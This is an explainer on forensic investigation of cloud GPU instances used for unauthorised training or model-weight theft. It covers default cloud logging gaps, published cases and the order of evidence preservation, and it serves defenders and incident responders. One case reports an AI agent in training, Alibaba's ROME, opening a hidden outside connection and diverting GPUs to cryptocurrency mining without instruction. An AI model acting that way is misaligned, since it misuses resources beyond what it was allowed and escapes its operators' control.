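# Forensic investigation of cloud GPU instances used for unauthorised model training or model-weight theft

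## What is being investigated, and what traces does a cloud leave?

Forensic investigation of cloud GPU instances is a branch of digital forensics. Investigators work out what happened when someone misused rented computers built for artificial intelligence (AI) or copied an AI model from them. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Developers train large neural networks on servers full of GPUs, and many rent these servers from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. A GPU instance is a rented server, virtual or physical, with one or more GPUs.

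Investigators look for two kinds of wrongdoing. The first is unauthorised use of GPUs, in which somebody trains or runs a model on machines that another party pays for. The victim loses money and capacity, which investigators count in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether it worked or sat idle. The culprit's gain is the arithmetic actually done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The second kind is the copying of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit) can run the model without having paid to train it. The victim still has the original, so the copying may go unnoticed.

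Unauthorised training and weight theft can happen separately or together. An intruder may find a company account with a generous GPU allowance but no models worth stealing, and train their own model there. A departing employee may download a finished model from storage without ever starting a GPU. Someone may also do both by loading the company's model onto an instance in the company's account, training it further at the company's expense, and sending out the result. The stolen file then won't match any file the company ever owned byte for byte, which makes the theft harder to prove. In *Becoming the trainer*, an IBM study of attacks on training infrastructure, Hawkins calls training the most critical phase of a model's life cycle. That makes sense, since one set of credentials may give access to the code, the data and the newest weights.

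Unauthorised training and weight theft can resemble two better-known abuses, cryptojacking and LLMjacking. Cryptojackers use stolen computing resources to mine cryptocurrency. LLMjackers use stolen access to run hosted language models at the victim's expense. AWS describes a case in which attackers harvested credentials through a flaw in a web application, then used Bedrock, its service for hosted models, without authorisation. LLMjackers can send prompts and get answers, but they never receive the weights. Any of these abuses can first appear as an unexplained rise in the bill, so an investigator cannot identify the abuse from the rise alone.

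It also does not show who was responsible. The actor may be an outsider with stolen credentials, an insider with valid ones, or an automated agent, meaning software that acts in the account with its own credentials. For an outsider, it is usually enough to show that the owner of the credentials did not make the request. This does not work for an insider, because the owner did make it. If an engineer launches eight GPUs every working day, the log entry looks the same on the day she trains a private model, and it does not record whether she had permission. Investigators have to check that in project records, job tickets and policies. An automated agent raises a similar difficulty, because it may have followed instructions from an outsider, from an employee, or that nobody meant to give.

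### One training job, from login to deletion

Suppose a researcher runs a routine, legitimate job, training a language model overnight on a single eight-GPU instance. A thief's job would go through much the same steps and leave much the same records, so it helps to learn the ordinary case first.

The researcher signs in to a cloud account, where identity and access management (IAM) controls what each identity may do. She is a principal, which is the IAM term for any identity that can act in the account, whether a user, a role or a service. A role is a set of permissions that a principal can take on temporarily. When she takes one on, the provider issues temporary credentials, and the period in which she acts with them is a role session. She can use one role session to obtain another, which is called role chaining, and each new session adds a step between her and the actions taken.

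Next she asks for a machine. Her request goes to the control plane, the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting cloud resources. The provider logs this control-plane action as a management event, which records the principal, the request and the time. In a mining case from AWS's guide to investigations with CloudTrail, its logging service, the intruder's session began at 18:06:22 and the request to build the mining machines followed at 18:07:12. The responders inferred from the 50-second gap that the intruder had come with a prepared script. The request went to CloudFormation, a service that builds sets of resources from a template. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* explains that such a request can trigger calls to other services, including the one that rents out servers, and that a field in each event shows whether a service made the call. An investigator who searches only for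 server launches may therefore find a service listed as the caller, and need the earlier CloudFormation event to identify the person behind it.

Billing begins when the instance starts. The instance now has memory and disks, which come in two kinds that matter to an investigator. A network-attached disk is separate from the server, and its owner can take a snapshot of it, which is a point-in-time copy. An instance store consists of disks physically attached to the server, and its contents are lost when the instance stops or terminates.

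The instance then loads the code and data. The training data usually sit in a storage bucket, a container for files in the provider's storage service (S3, at AWS). Each time the job reads a file from the bucket, the provider records a data event, a log entry for an action on stored data, but only if the customer has asked for such logging. Copies of the scripts, the configuration files and perhaps the data themselves end up on the instance's disks, and investigators may learn more about the job's purpose from these copies than from any provider's log.

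The GPUs run for the next ten hours, during which the control plane may log very little. Management events don't record what a GPU is computing. The evidence for these hours is GPU telemetry, which consists of time series of GPU utilisation, memory use, power draw and interconnect traffic. The customer typically has it only if a monitoring program was collecting it at the time. The instance's memory holds the running program, the weights as they change and often the credentials in use, but only for as long as the instance lasts.

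The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training. A checkpoint always contains weights and may also contain the optimiser state, the running quantities that the training algorithm needs to resume where it left off. If the job writes the checkpoint to a bucket, the upload is another data event. The upload may also appear in a flow log, which records the addresses, ports, times and byte counts of network connections, but not their content.

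Flow logs need careful reading because a connection marked as inbound can carry most of its data out. In a worked example from Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs*, an outside address connects to a machine on the customer's network, and the log marks the flow as inbound. Microsoft gives the total traffic as 5,256,000 bytes. Split by direction, that is 618,048 bytes sent by the outside machine and 4,637,952 bytes received by it.

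Egress is data leaving an instance, an account or the provider's network, and a transfer may not cross all three boundaries. A checkpoint saved to the company's own bucket leaves only the instance, while a copy sent to a stranger's bucket at the same provider leaves the account but not the provider's network.

In the morning the researcher terminates the instance. The provider logs one more management event and stops charging for the instance. The contents of its memory and instance store are gone. Only data stored elsewhere remains: the bucket with its checkpoints, any snapshots, any logs someone had enabled, and the bill.

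### What the logs hold when nobody has configured them

Many victims had never changed the default settings, so the defaults determine how much evidence an investigator starts with. These are mostly the same across the three large providers, though the names differ. The table lists the equivalents; "VPC" stands for virtual private cloud, the customer's private network inside the provider's.

| Evidence | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
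|---|---|---|---|
| Control-plane actions | CloudTrail: management events, recorded automatically | Cloud Audit Logs: Admin Activity and System Event logs, always written | Activity Log: creations, updates and deletions, recorded automatically |
| Reads and writes of stored files | CloudTrail data events: off | Data Access logs: off, except for the BigQuery data warehouse | Resource logs: off |
| Network connections | VPC Flow Logs: none until the customer creates a flow log | VPC Flow Logs: none until the customer creates a configuration | Virtual network flow logs: none until the customer enables them |

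The records in the top row are reliable. AWS describes its default event history as immutable, though it covers only the last 90 days. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, a customer cannot disable Admin Activity logs, even by switching off the logging interface. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* states that customers cannot change or delete entries, and that Azure does not store who created a resource anywhere else.

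The main gap is in the second row. AWS's *Logging data events* lists reading a file from S3 and reading a disk snapshot block by block among the events that CloudTrail does not log by default. Unauthorised training is therefore much more likely than weight theft to leave a record by default. To train a model on someone else's account, a culprit has to launch an instance or take over one already running, and all three providers log a launch by default. To steal a model, he may need only to read a file, which none of them records in these logs by default. Some thefts do leave a record, since making a disk snapshot, for example, is a control-plane action, but an empty log of file reads is not evidence that nobody read the files. On Google Cloud the gap can persist even with Data Access logging on, because Google Cloud generates no audit logs for resources that their owner has made public.

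The default logs also differ in whether they record an intruder's reconnaissance. In another case from its guide, AWS found the first sign of the intruder in a CloudTrail record of a request to list the account's buckets. Google Cloud puts requests that only read configuration in the Data Access class, which is off by default, and Azure's Activity Log does not typically capture reads, so the same reconnaissance could well leave no trace in either provider's default logs.

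In the same AWS case, the intruder listed the contents of a bucket at 14:31:25 and began deleting files at 14:45:12. The responders infer from the lack of other CloudTrail events that the intruder spent the interval choosing targets and preparing a script. But the bucket's access log, a separate record that AWS also reproduces, contains two copy operations during that interval, at 14:34:15 and 14:34:20, in which a financial report and a customer database were copied. AWS presents the case as a real-world scenario but uses placeholder account numbers and addresses, so it is best read as a teaching version, and not too much should depend on the exact times. Even so, it shows that a gap in one log does not establish that the intruder was inactive. If the copied files had been model weights, the CloudTrail events alone would not have revealed the theft.

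The byte counts in the third row differ in quality. Azure reports the packets and bytes of each flow in both directions. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* explains that Google samples packets and combines the sample for each connection into one entry, so a total from Google is an estimate. Azure accounts may also hold logs in an older format tied to network security groups. Microsoft's *Flow logging for network security groups* gives 30 September 2027 as the retirement date for that format.

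### The customer's evidence and the provider's

In an ordinary computer investigation, the examiner takes the machine away, copies its disk and works on the copy. A cloud customer normally cannot do this, because the customer only rents capacity on a server that is in the provider's building and may be running other customers' instances at the same time. A network-attached disk is a share of a large storage system, so there is no single device to remove. Once an instance terminates, the provider can give the hardware to someone else. Renting a whole physical server avoids sharing it with other customers, but the other obstacles remain.

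The customer can obtain part of the evidence: management events, any data events and flow logs it enabled, disk snapshots, the memory of running instances, any telemetry it collected, and its bill. Only the provider has access to the physical hosts, the software that divides them into instances, the core of the network, and other customers' records.

Google's audit logs do not always show a customer exactly where a request came from. Suppose someone reads a company's weights from a virtual machine that belongs to a different organisation on Google Cloud and has no external address. Google Cloud replaces the machine's address in the company's log with "gce-internal-ip", so the company learns only that the request came from inside Google's cloud. It would need help from Google or a court to find out whose machine it was. The customer also cannot directly watch what the provider's staff do,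 although Google offers a log, Access Transparency, of what its employees do when they access a customer's content.

An intruder who controls the customer's account still cannot edit the provider's default log, which helps the investigator. But the customer has no hardware to check the record against and must therefore take much of it on trust.

### Five questions

An investigation of either wrong has to answer five questions, and no single layer of evidence answers all of them.

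1. Who acted? Management events lead to a principal. Getting from the principal to a person, or to a program and whoever set it going, takes further evidence.
2. When? Every layer has its own clock and its own delay. CloudTrail typically delivers an event within about 5 minutes and Azure within 3 to 20, so the time of an action and the time at which anyone could have seen it are different facts.
3. What ran? Disks and memory are the best witnesses to the program itself. Telemetry can show that the GPUs worked, and in what pattern, when the disks are gone.
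4. What left? Data events can identify the files that someone read, and flow logs the volume of traffic and its destination. Since flow logs carry no content, a transfer the size of a model is not yet proof that a model was in it.
5. How much was taken? For computing, the simplest measure is the one AWS used in the mining case, instance hours multiplied by the price of the instance type. The overnight job above comes to 80 GPU-hours on that kind of reckoning, even if the program crashed at midnight and the GPUs idled until morning. For weights, hours and prices are beside the point, and what counts is which files the thief has and whether they make up a model that runs.

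## Which thefts of GPU time and model weights are on record?

Companies and security firms have published a lot about stolen computing, often with call counts and bills. They have published much less about stolen weights, mostly announcements that a model had appeared online or that an intruder had reached one. Unauthorised training hardly appears in the record. When the purpose of a theft is known, the thief usually mined cryptocurrency or ran a model that someone else had trained.

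### Intruders who ran their own programs

The most prominent suspect is a Chinese espionage group that Google calls UNC6508. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026), the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) says it suspects the group of installing an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone may download) on its victims' cloud servers. This would have given the group free computing. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that it would also have kept the group's prompts away from the companies that sell access to commercial models and monitor their use.

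Press accounts differ over what Google is unsure of. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, writes that Google suspects UNC6508 of carrying out the activity, so the doubt is about who did it. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google also merely suspects that the break-in and installation took place. Gizmodo quotes a weaker statement from Google than either account, that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", which is consistent with either an experiment or a working installation.

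None of these accounts names a victim or the model, or gives the number of GPUs or how long they ran, so the GPU-hours can't be estimated. They also leave out which trace led Google to the model. Google already knew the group from intrusions at North American research organisations going back to 2023, some of which went unnoticed for more than a year. Ticong points out that such organisations already use so much computing that an extra AI workload is easy to overlook.

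Google's report also covers an intruder who entered a victim's cloud account with an exposed GitHub access token. According to SiliconANGLE, the intruder launched high-performance GPU instances in April at the victim's expense. SecurityBrief US is more cautious, saying that the intruder switched on AI services, launched compute instances and requested a higher GPU quota. A quota request is evidence that the intruder wanted GPUs, but an investigator would need a launch record or a bill to show that the victim paid for one.

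The ShadowRay campaigns are better documented. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines, and its job-submission interface did not require a password. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, regarded this as a design choice because it expected customers to run Ray only inside a trusted network, but many did not. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting their own jobs to exposed clusters since at least September 2023, and in November 2025 it described a further campaign that spread from one cluster to the next. Oligo published the attackers' commands and the mining programs it found, and mining is the activity it documented best. It also showed that intruders could reach passwords and access tokens on the clusters, including tokens for Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Such a token may let an intruder download a company's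 private models, but proving that anyone did would require separate evidence.

Microsoft (2026) found similar aims in attacks on three other pieces of AI software: LiteLLM (a gateway that routes requests to models), RAGFlow (a retrieval platform) and Kestra (a workflow tool). The attackers wanted credentials, lasting access and a way to make money from the computers.

One case apparently involved no intruder. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training an AI agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Their paper *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in, but the alerts kept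 returning at irregular times across several training runs. When they matched the firewall's timestamps against their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted GPUs to mining, though it had no instructions in its prompts to do either.

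This was a good investigation, because the firewall alerts alone would have fitted an outside attack equally well. The researchers settled the question with a second log, which most victims of an ordinary intrusion would not have. However, their account is only a few paragraphs long, and outsiders cannot check the correlation without the underlying logs. The researchers also do not say how much GPU time was lost.

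The remaining cases of stolen cloud computing mostly involve cryptocurrency mining, such as a campaign that AWS described and the prosecution of Charles Parks, who defrauded cloud providers to get computing power. One exception is an intrusion documented by the security firm Sysdig, in which the intruder launched a GPU instance for an unclear purpose.

### Intruders who ran hosted models

LLMjacking has by far the best figures, although it is the abuse least like training. According to Sysdig, researchers published the first documented attacks in mid-2024. The fullest account since then is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and based on several incidents Mandiant handled that year. Its main figures, quoted in Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), are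 more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes an attacker who supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models. The attacker made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. In several of Mandiant's incidents, the victim's AI services were switched off until the intruders turned them on with stolen keys. These victims have no legitimate AI traffic to separate from the thief's, and switching on a service should leave a management event.

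Some of Google's claims about the resale trade are inferences. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google concludes that only stolen keys could make this profitable. It also thinks the service's outages probably occurred because victims found the break-ins and revoked the keys. Both conclusions are plausible, but neither links any customer's request to a particular victim's account.

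Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed security incidents between October and early November 2026. Wiz also traced the use of two companies' keys that had leaked through one of these platforms. Within 30 minutes of each theft, someone sent a single test request from a home internet address. One key was then used for between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz takes to be checks that it still worked. On the fourth day, it was used for about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock in 30 hours, some 90% of which succeeded. After a week, the other key was used for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours from one address, more than a million of which succeeded.

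The same version of the same program had tested both keys beforehand, which suggests a shared tool or supplier. It doesn't establish that one group broke into all 14 platforms. Wiz found no common vulnerability and didn't find enough evidence to blame a single culprit.

The number of calls is a poor guide to the financial damage. Wiz valued the combined use of its two keys at more than $100,000 at list prices, or about six cents for each of roughly 1.7 million successful calls. The attacker supplying Jet Night cost the victim nearly two dollars a call. These figures are all rounded or open-ended, but rounding can't explain a gap of about thirtyfold. Providers charge by the model and the amount of text processed, so an investigator needs those details to estimate what the traffic cost.

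### Weights that got out

The early cases are leaks that anyone could verify. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sold AI writing and image generation, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. The company mentioned proprietary software and source code, but the files that soon circulated online also contained the weights of its image generator. Strangers could confirm this by downloading the files and making pictures with them.

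In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. Nobody needed to break into Meta's cloud, since many people outside the company already had legitimate copies. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu", and others noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. In both cases, logs from the developer's GPU cluster would have been little help in finding the leaker, because the copying took place somewhere else.

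More recently, attackers have stolen AI material from companies and demanded money. Mandiant worked on several such cases in North America and Europe in the second quarter of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* lists models, prompts, source code and research among the material taken across these cases. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes a healthcare organisation that lost drug research and a proprietary AI model, and an AI media company that lost source code, prompts, secrets and "model scripts".

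The media company's case is not evidence of weight theft, because scripts are code, not weights. The healthcare case probably is, because a "proprietary model" would ordinarily include its weights. But the published accounts do not list the files or give their storage location, so the model could have come from either an ordinary file server or a GPU instance.

The Fireworks AI case comes closest to involving theft of both GPU time and model weights. The company runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it detected someone using its internal credentials to read secrets stored with customers' evaluation jobs. Three days later, in its first notice, it reported no sign that the intruder had reached models. A month after that, it revised its account to say that, for a limited set of accounts, the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models",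 as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, renders "incomplete models" as unfinished model weights.

By then, in another intrusion, attackers had compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October they used it to reach those machines and run what Fireworks calls an unauthorised workload, which Fireworks detected the same day. Greig quotes the company as saying that the workload led to further "customer data impact". That sounds more like a program for finding or copying data than a training job, but Fireworks has not said what the workload was.

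Fireworks has acknowledged that intruders reached unfinished weights and ran something on its machines, but it has not publicly established that the two are connected. "Affected" could mean that the intruder copied the weights or only had access to them, and an unfinished model may not be good enough to use. Fireworks links the early October breach to a criminal group but has not named anyone for the later one. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was still investigating when Fireworks issued its November notice.

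In the Fireworks breach, an attacker took a key that the coding company Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy data from a storage bucket the companies shared, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The bucket held records of coding sessions, some of which contained passwords. The same key would presumably have been enough to copy model checkpoints if the bucket had held any. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder there also reached internal datasets and credentials in July.

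### Insiders have mostly taken documents

The leading criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors showed that he had taken more than a thousand files about the chips, networking and software of Google's AI supercomputers, but they did not accuse him of taking a trained model.

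According to the indictment, he copied text from company files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Many searches for large transfers would miss files this small. Google searched his network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in China as the head of a start-up, and it found uploads that had begun in May 2022, more than a year and a half earlier. The same method would not work for several hundred gigabytes of model weights, so the case offers only limited guidance on how an insider would take them.

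xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made comparable accusations in a civil suit of August 2025. It alleged that a former engineer, Xuechen Li, had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a competitor. A complaint is one side's account, and this one concerned trade secrets in general, with no demonstration that Grok's weights had left the company.

### Distillation is not weight theft

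Headlines about "model theft" often refer to distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. The person doing this never receives the original weights. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) relays Google's description of distillation as intellectual property theft through legitimate access, without a network intrusion.

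ITmedia cites a campaign against Google's models that used more than 100 million prompts, and describes attackers who spread their questions over thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists distillation among the kinds of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

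Distillation and weight theft leave different evidence. A distiller leaves account registrations, payments and prompts with the company that serves the model. Someone who steals a weights file may leave traces of a storage read, a disk snapshot or a large outbound transfer, and need never send the model a prompt. Stolen weights start out numerically identical to the victim's, while a distilled model has its own weights and may even have a different architecture. Both distillation and theft can produce a model that gives similar answers to the original, so the resemblance that revealed the origin of "miqu" would not by itself have proved that someone had copied a file.

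Distillation can still involve stolen computing, because the imitating model may be trained on hijacked GPUs. Finding millions of another model's answers on a hijacked GPU instance would be evidence of unauthorised training and perhaps of distillation, but not of the theft of the other model's weights.

### Who writes the record

Nobody appears to have published a full forensic report on weights stolen from a cloud GPU cluster. Such a report would trace named files from storage to a destination, identify the credentials used, and include the logs so that others could check the conclusion. The Fireworks notices are the closest, but they are company summaries of an unfinished investigation.

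Most of the detailed accounts come from security vendors and cloud providers describing attacks they caught. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's September report draws on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of known groups, and the defences of its own platforms. A theft at a company that did not hire Mandiant, by a group that Google does not track, could easily be missing. These firms also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which is no reason to disbelieve their logs but does give them an incentive to publish the alarming cases first.

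Decoys bias the sample in another direction, toward outside attackers. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems they had set up, according to Techzine. These decoys attract people who scan the internet for exposed machines, but not a company's own engineers, who already have logins.

The thefts that become public are mostly those that someone had a reason to reveal or could not hide. LLMjackers leave the victim with a bill, extortionists have to tell the victim what they hold, and leakers want people to download the file. A competitor or intelligence service that copied a model for private use would want to keep the theft secret. Google stated in February 2026 that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by the most advanced hacking groups, but this is limited evidence that none occurred,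 since Google may not be able to see them all.

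## What must be preserved before an instance disappears?

Terminating a GPU instance stops an unfamiliar training job, the instance charges and any upload in progress, but it also erases the machine's memory and instance store, which may hold the best evidence of what the job was. Training programs often write checkpoints to the instance store because it is faster than a network disk, and copy them to a bucket later or not at all. Termination can therefore destroy the only copy of the model at the centre of the case.

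How long responders can wait depends on what the intruder is doing. If the intruder is only training a model, an extra hour spent collecting evidence is cheap, since an eight-GPU server typically costs tens of dollars an hour. An upload of weights is far more urgent. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, which can be uploaded in under two and a half minutes at one gigabyte a second. Nobody can capture a large server's memory that fast, so responders who see such a transfer under way should cut the network first, even if they lose evidence by doing so.

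### What a reboot, a stop or a termination destroys

The table shows what survives on AWS, where network disks are called EBS (Elastic Block Store) volumes. A spot instance is spare capacity that AWS rents out at a discount and can take back when needed.

| Event | System memory | GPU memory | Instance store | Network disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | Gone | Gone | Survives | Survives |
| Stop | Gone | Gone | Gone | Survives |
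| Termination | Gone | Gone | Gone | Depends on each disk's setting |
| Spot reclamation, by default | Gone | Gone | Gone | Depends on each disk's setting |

A reboot destroys the least evidence because, as AWS explains, the instance stays on the same physical host and keeps its local disks. GPU memory is the easiest of the four to lose because the driver frees it when the program using it exits. Killing the job therefore erases that evidence even if the machine keeps running.

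Stopping an instance is safer than terminating it for data on network disks, but both erase the instance store. According to AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, every block in the instance store is cryptographically erased when the instance stops, hibernates or terminates, so AWS will not be able to provide the data later. Hibernating an instance to save its system memory to a network disk therefore destroys the instance store data. A machine image based on EBS also leaves out the instance store.

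A setting called delete on termination determines whether a network disk is deleted with its instance. AWS's *Preserve data when an instance is terminated* lists the defaults. By default, a root disk attached at launch is deleted. A data disk attached at launch is kept if someone used the web console, but deleted if they used the command line. Disks attached later are kept either way. An intruder who launches instances with a script will therefore probably leave less behind than one who uses the console, even if unintentionally. The machine image can set a different default, so responders should check the setting for each disk, which they can change while the instance is running.

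Responders may not be able to choose when a spot instance shuts down, because the cloud provider can reclaim it. AWS terminates reclaimed instances by default, according to *Behavior of Spot Instance interruptions*. It issues a warning two minutes ahead, but only on a best-effort basis, according to *Spot Instance interruption notices*. At one gigabyte per second, responders could copy 120 gigabytes in two minutes, which is less than the size of the 70-billion-parameter model above. Google Cloud and Azure ordinarily give about 30 seconds' warning.

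### The order of collection

The general rule is to collect the evidence that will vanish soonest first. On a GPU instance, responders would record the instance's metadata and the state of its GPU processes, capture system memory, isolate the machine from the network, snapshot the network disks, copy the instance store, export the logs, and only then stop the machine. AWS's incident-response guide puts disk snapshots before memory capture and isolation after both.

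Responders collect metadata first because it takes seconds and doesn't disturb the machine. The control plane supplies the instance's type, addresses, disk image, firewall rules and launch time. AWS's *How instance termination works* notes that a terminated instance stays visible in the console only for a short time. AWS recommends that responders then turn on termination protection (which attackers sometimes set themselves, to slow the owner down), set the shutdown behavior to "stop" instead of "terminate", and turn off delete on termination for every disk. None of these settings prevents a shutdown from inside the operating system, so an intruder with administrator rights on the machine can still erase the instance store with one command.

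The state of the GPU processes is the list of programs using each GPU, with their command lines, memory use, open files and network connections. Collecting it means running commands on the suspect machine, which overwrites a little of its memory, and AWS advises capturing memory first. For a GPU job, there is a good case for running a few commands before the capture, because they take seconds and the job may finish or crash during a long capture. A running program can also keep a deleted script open, and on Linux a responder can copy the script out until the program exits. Responders should record each command and send its output off the machine.

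System memory comes next, because it can hold passwords, decryption keys and data not yet written to disk. Copying it is slow on servers built for training. AWS's p5.48xlarge, an eight-GPU machine, has two tebibytes of memory, which takes about 37 minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second. The contents keep changing during the copy, so the image combines data from moments more than half an hour apart. Standard tools capture system memory but not GPU memory.

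Capturing the instance's memory may not be possible. The capture tool runs inside the machine and needs administrator access, which the owner may not have if an intruder launched the instance with his own login key. AWS's *Automated Forensics Orchestrator for Amazon EC2* is meant to cut the time from detection to acquired evidence to minutes, but it works on machines already enrolled in Systems Manager, AWS's remote-administration service. A company's own servers may well be enrolled, but an instance launched by an intruder is less likely to be.

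Responders should capture memory before isolating the instance, because cutting its network connection can destroy evidence. A program may exit when its connection drops, and a training job spread over several servers will often crash on all of them when one stops responding. The responders' tools may need the network too. In AWS's *Automate incident response and forensics*, the scripts download the AWS command-line tool if the instance doesn't have it, and the capture fails if that download fails. Responders should also remove the instance from any auto-scaling group before isolating it. AWS automatically replaces machines in these groups when they seem unhealthy, and isolation can make the instance seem unhealthy, so AWS may terminate it.

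Responders usually isolate an instance by changing its security group, the set of firewall rules attached to it. This blocks new connections, but AWS warns in its guide that existing tracked connections stay open, so an upload of weights that began before the change may continue until it finishes. A network access control list does cut existing connections, but it affects every machine in the same subnet. Neither measure disables the intruder's credentials, which still work from anywhere and may allow the intruder to terminate the instance or delete the snapshots. Responders therefore need to disable the credentials as well. Deactivating an access key is better than deleting it, because deletion is irreversible.

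AWS has a reasonable argument for taking the snapshots earlier. A snapshot records the disk as it was when the snapshot started, runs nothing inside the machine, and takes seconds to request. If the memory tool writes its output to the instance's own disk, it may also overwrite deleted files that an earlier snapshot would have caught. Investigators can avoid choosing between the two orders by taking one snapshot before the memory capture and another after isolation. The second adds little to the storage cost because AWS stores only the blocks that have changed.

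The instance store is harder to preserve because responders can't snapshot it or attach it to another machine. They have to copy the files out through the suspect operating system while it is still running. Copying the p5.48xlarge's local disk, which holds about 30 terabytes, would take more than eight hours at one gigabyte a second, so responders should prioritise the newest checkpoints, the training scripts and configuration, and the job's own logs. Many training programs delete old checkpoints as they write new ones, and pausing the process without ending it stops that. The copies should go to a bucket in another account, through the one network path left open. The credentials used should be able to add files but not read or delete them, because whoever controls the suspect machine can use any credentials placed on it.

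Responders can leave the logs until late in the process because the provider normally keeps them for weeks or months. A second person can export them in parallel, and should do so immediately if the intruder has permission to delete them. Responders should stop the instance last, and should not terminate it until someone has checked that the copies open. While the instance is stopped, the only charge is for its disks.

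### Logs that expire, and logs that never existed

CloudTrail's event history covers a rolling 90 days, so if an intruder first logged in 85 days ago, the owner has five days to save the record. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, a search covers one account and one Region (one of AWS's geographical areas) and can filter on only one attribute besides time. Intruders may launch GPUs in a Region that the company never uses, so responders have to repeat the search in every Region and every account. A customer who had set up a trail, which continuously exports events to a bucket, may have years of records.

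The same AWS page recommends CloudTrail Lake, a query service, for searching across Regions. But AWS closed the service to new customers on 31 May 2026 (*CloudTrail Lake availability change*), so a victim who had not signed up by then needs another tool. The standard retention periods are 400 days for Google Cloud's Admin Activity logs and 90 days for Azure's Activity Log.

Even if a customer turned on data events, the log may have gaps, because AWS lets customers choose which files to cover and whether to log reads, writes or both. If a company logged only writes, its log would look complete because it would list every checkpoint saved, but it would not show who downloaded them.

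Flow logs have a similar limitation, because the customer chooses whether to record accepted traffic, rejected traffic or both. Tenable's *3.7 Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs*, which reproduces a widely used security benchmark, gives a sample command that records only rejected traffic. A company that used it would pass the check, but a successful upload would not appear in its logs. The intruder can also delete a flow log, but AWS's *Flow logs basics* explains that this only stops further recording. Existing records stay in their destination until someone deletes them there.

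GPU telemetry on an ordinary AWS instance requires an NVIDIA driver and a monitoring agent configured to collect GPU metrics, according to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*. An intruder who launches an instance has no reason to install the agent. Where telemetry exists, CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, keeps it after the instance is gone, but in less detail as it ages. According to AWS's *GetMetricStatistics*, CloudWatch keeps readings more frequent than once a minute for 3 hours, one-minute readings for 15 days, five-minute readings for 63 days and hourly readings for 455 days.

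AWS notes that a request for one-minute readings older than 15 days returns nothing, which investigators could mistake for an idle machine. Hourly averages can also hide short bursts of activity. Ten minutes at full load in an otherwise idle hour averages about 17%, so investigators should request the hourly maximum as well.

Responders cannot recover data events, flow logs or GPU telemetry that were not being collected at the time. They should still turn on collection at the start of the response, because the intruder may be active. A new flow log can take several minutes to begin recording, which is a reason to create it before the other slow steps on the list.

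### When there is no disk to copy

A container is a packaged program that shares an operating system with others. The files it writes to its own layer of storage are usually lost when the system removes the container, and cluster software may remove and replace a failed container automatically within seconds. If the customer runs the underlying server, responders can stop new work from being assigned to it and treat it like any other instance. They should save the container image by its digest, a hash of its contents, because someone can later reassign a name such as "latest" to a different image.

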